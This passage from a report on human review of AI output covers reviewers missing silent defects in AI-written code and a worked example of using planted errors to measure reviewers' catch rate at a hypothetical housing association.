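Any extra alertness after a visible failure seems to have faded quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small and come from only 18 people, so they are not enough to conclude that one sound draft undoes the effect. But in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment, early mistakes by the AI also did not make people noticeably better at catching later ones.

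Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, although the longer figure includes the time spent on the repair. Their confidence ratings didn't help identify the missed defects, because in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

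For the invented housing association, planted errors would probably work better as a measurement than as training. Suppose its improved tool produces 1,000 letters a month, ten of them flawed, and the manager adds 20 letters with planted errors. If reviewers catch ten of the 20, the plausible range for their catch rate is roughly:

catch rate ± 2 × √(catch rate × (1 − catch rate) ÷ number of planted errors)

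= 0.50 ± 2 × √(0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 20) = 0.50 ± 0.22

After five months and 100 planted errors, the margin would shrink to about 0.10. At a minute per letter, reviewers would spend an extra 20 minutes a month, and somebody would have to prepare the flawed letters and make sure no tenant received one.

The benefit to reviewers' alertness is less certain. They would now see a flawed letter about once in 34 instead of once in 100, which still leaves long runs of sound letters. If the planted errors raised the catch rate from a tenth to a third, the number of real flawed letters sent would fall from nine a month to about seven.

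The manager would also have to plant the right kinds of error. Wrong dates and misspelled names are easy to invent, but a reviewer who catches all of them may still not notice that a letter leaves out the offer of a heater. Some of the 20 letters should therefore contain no false statements but omit an answer the tenant needed.
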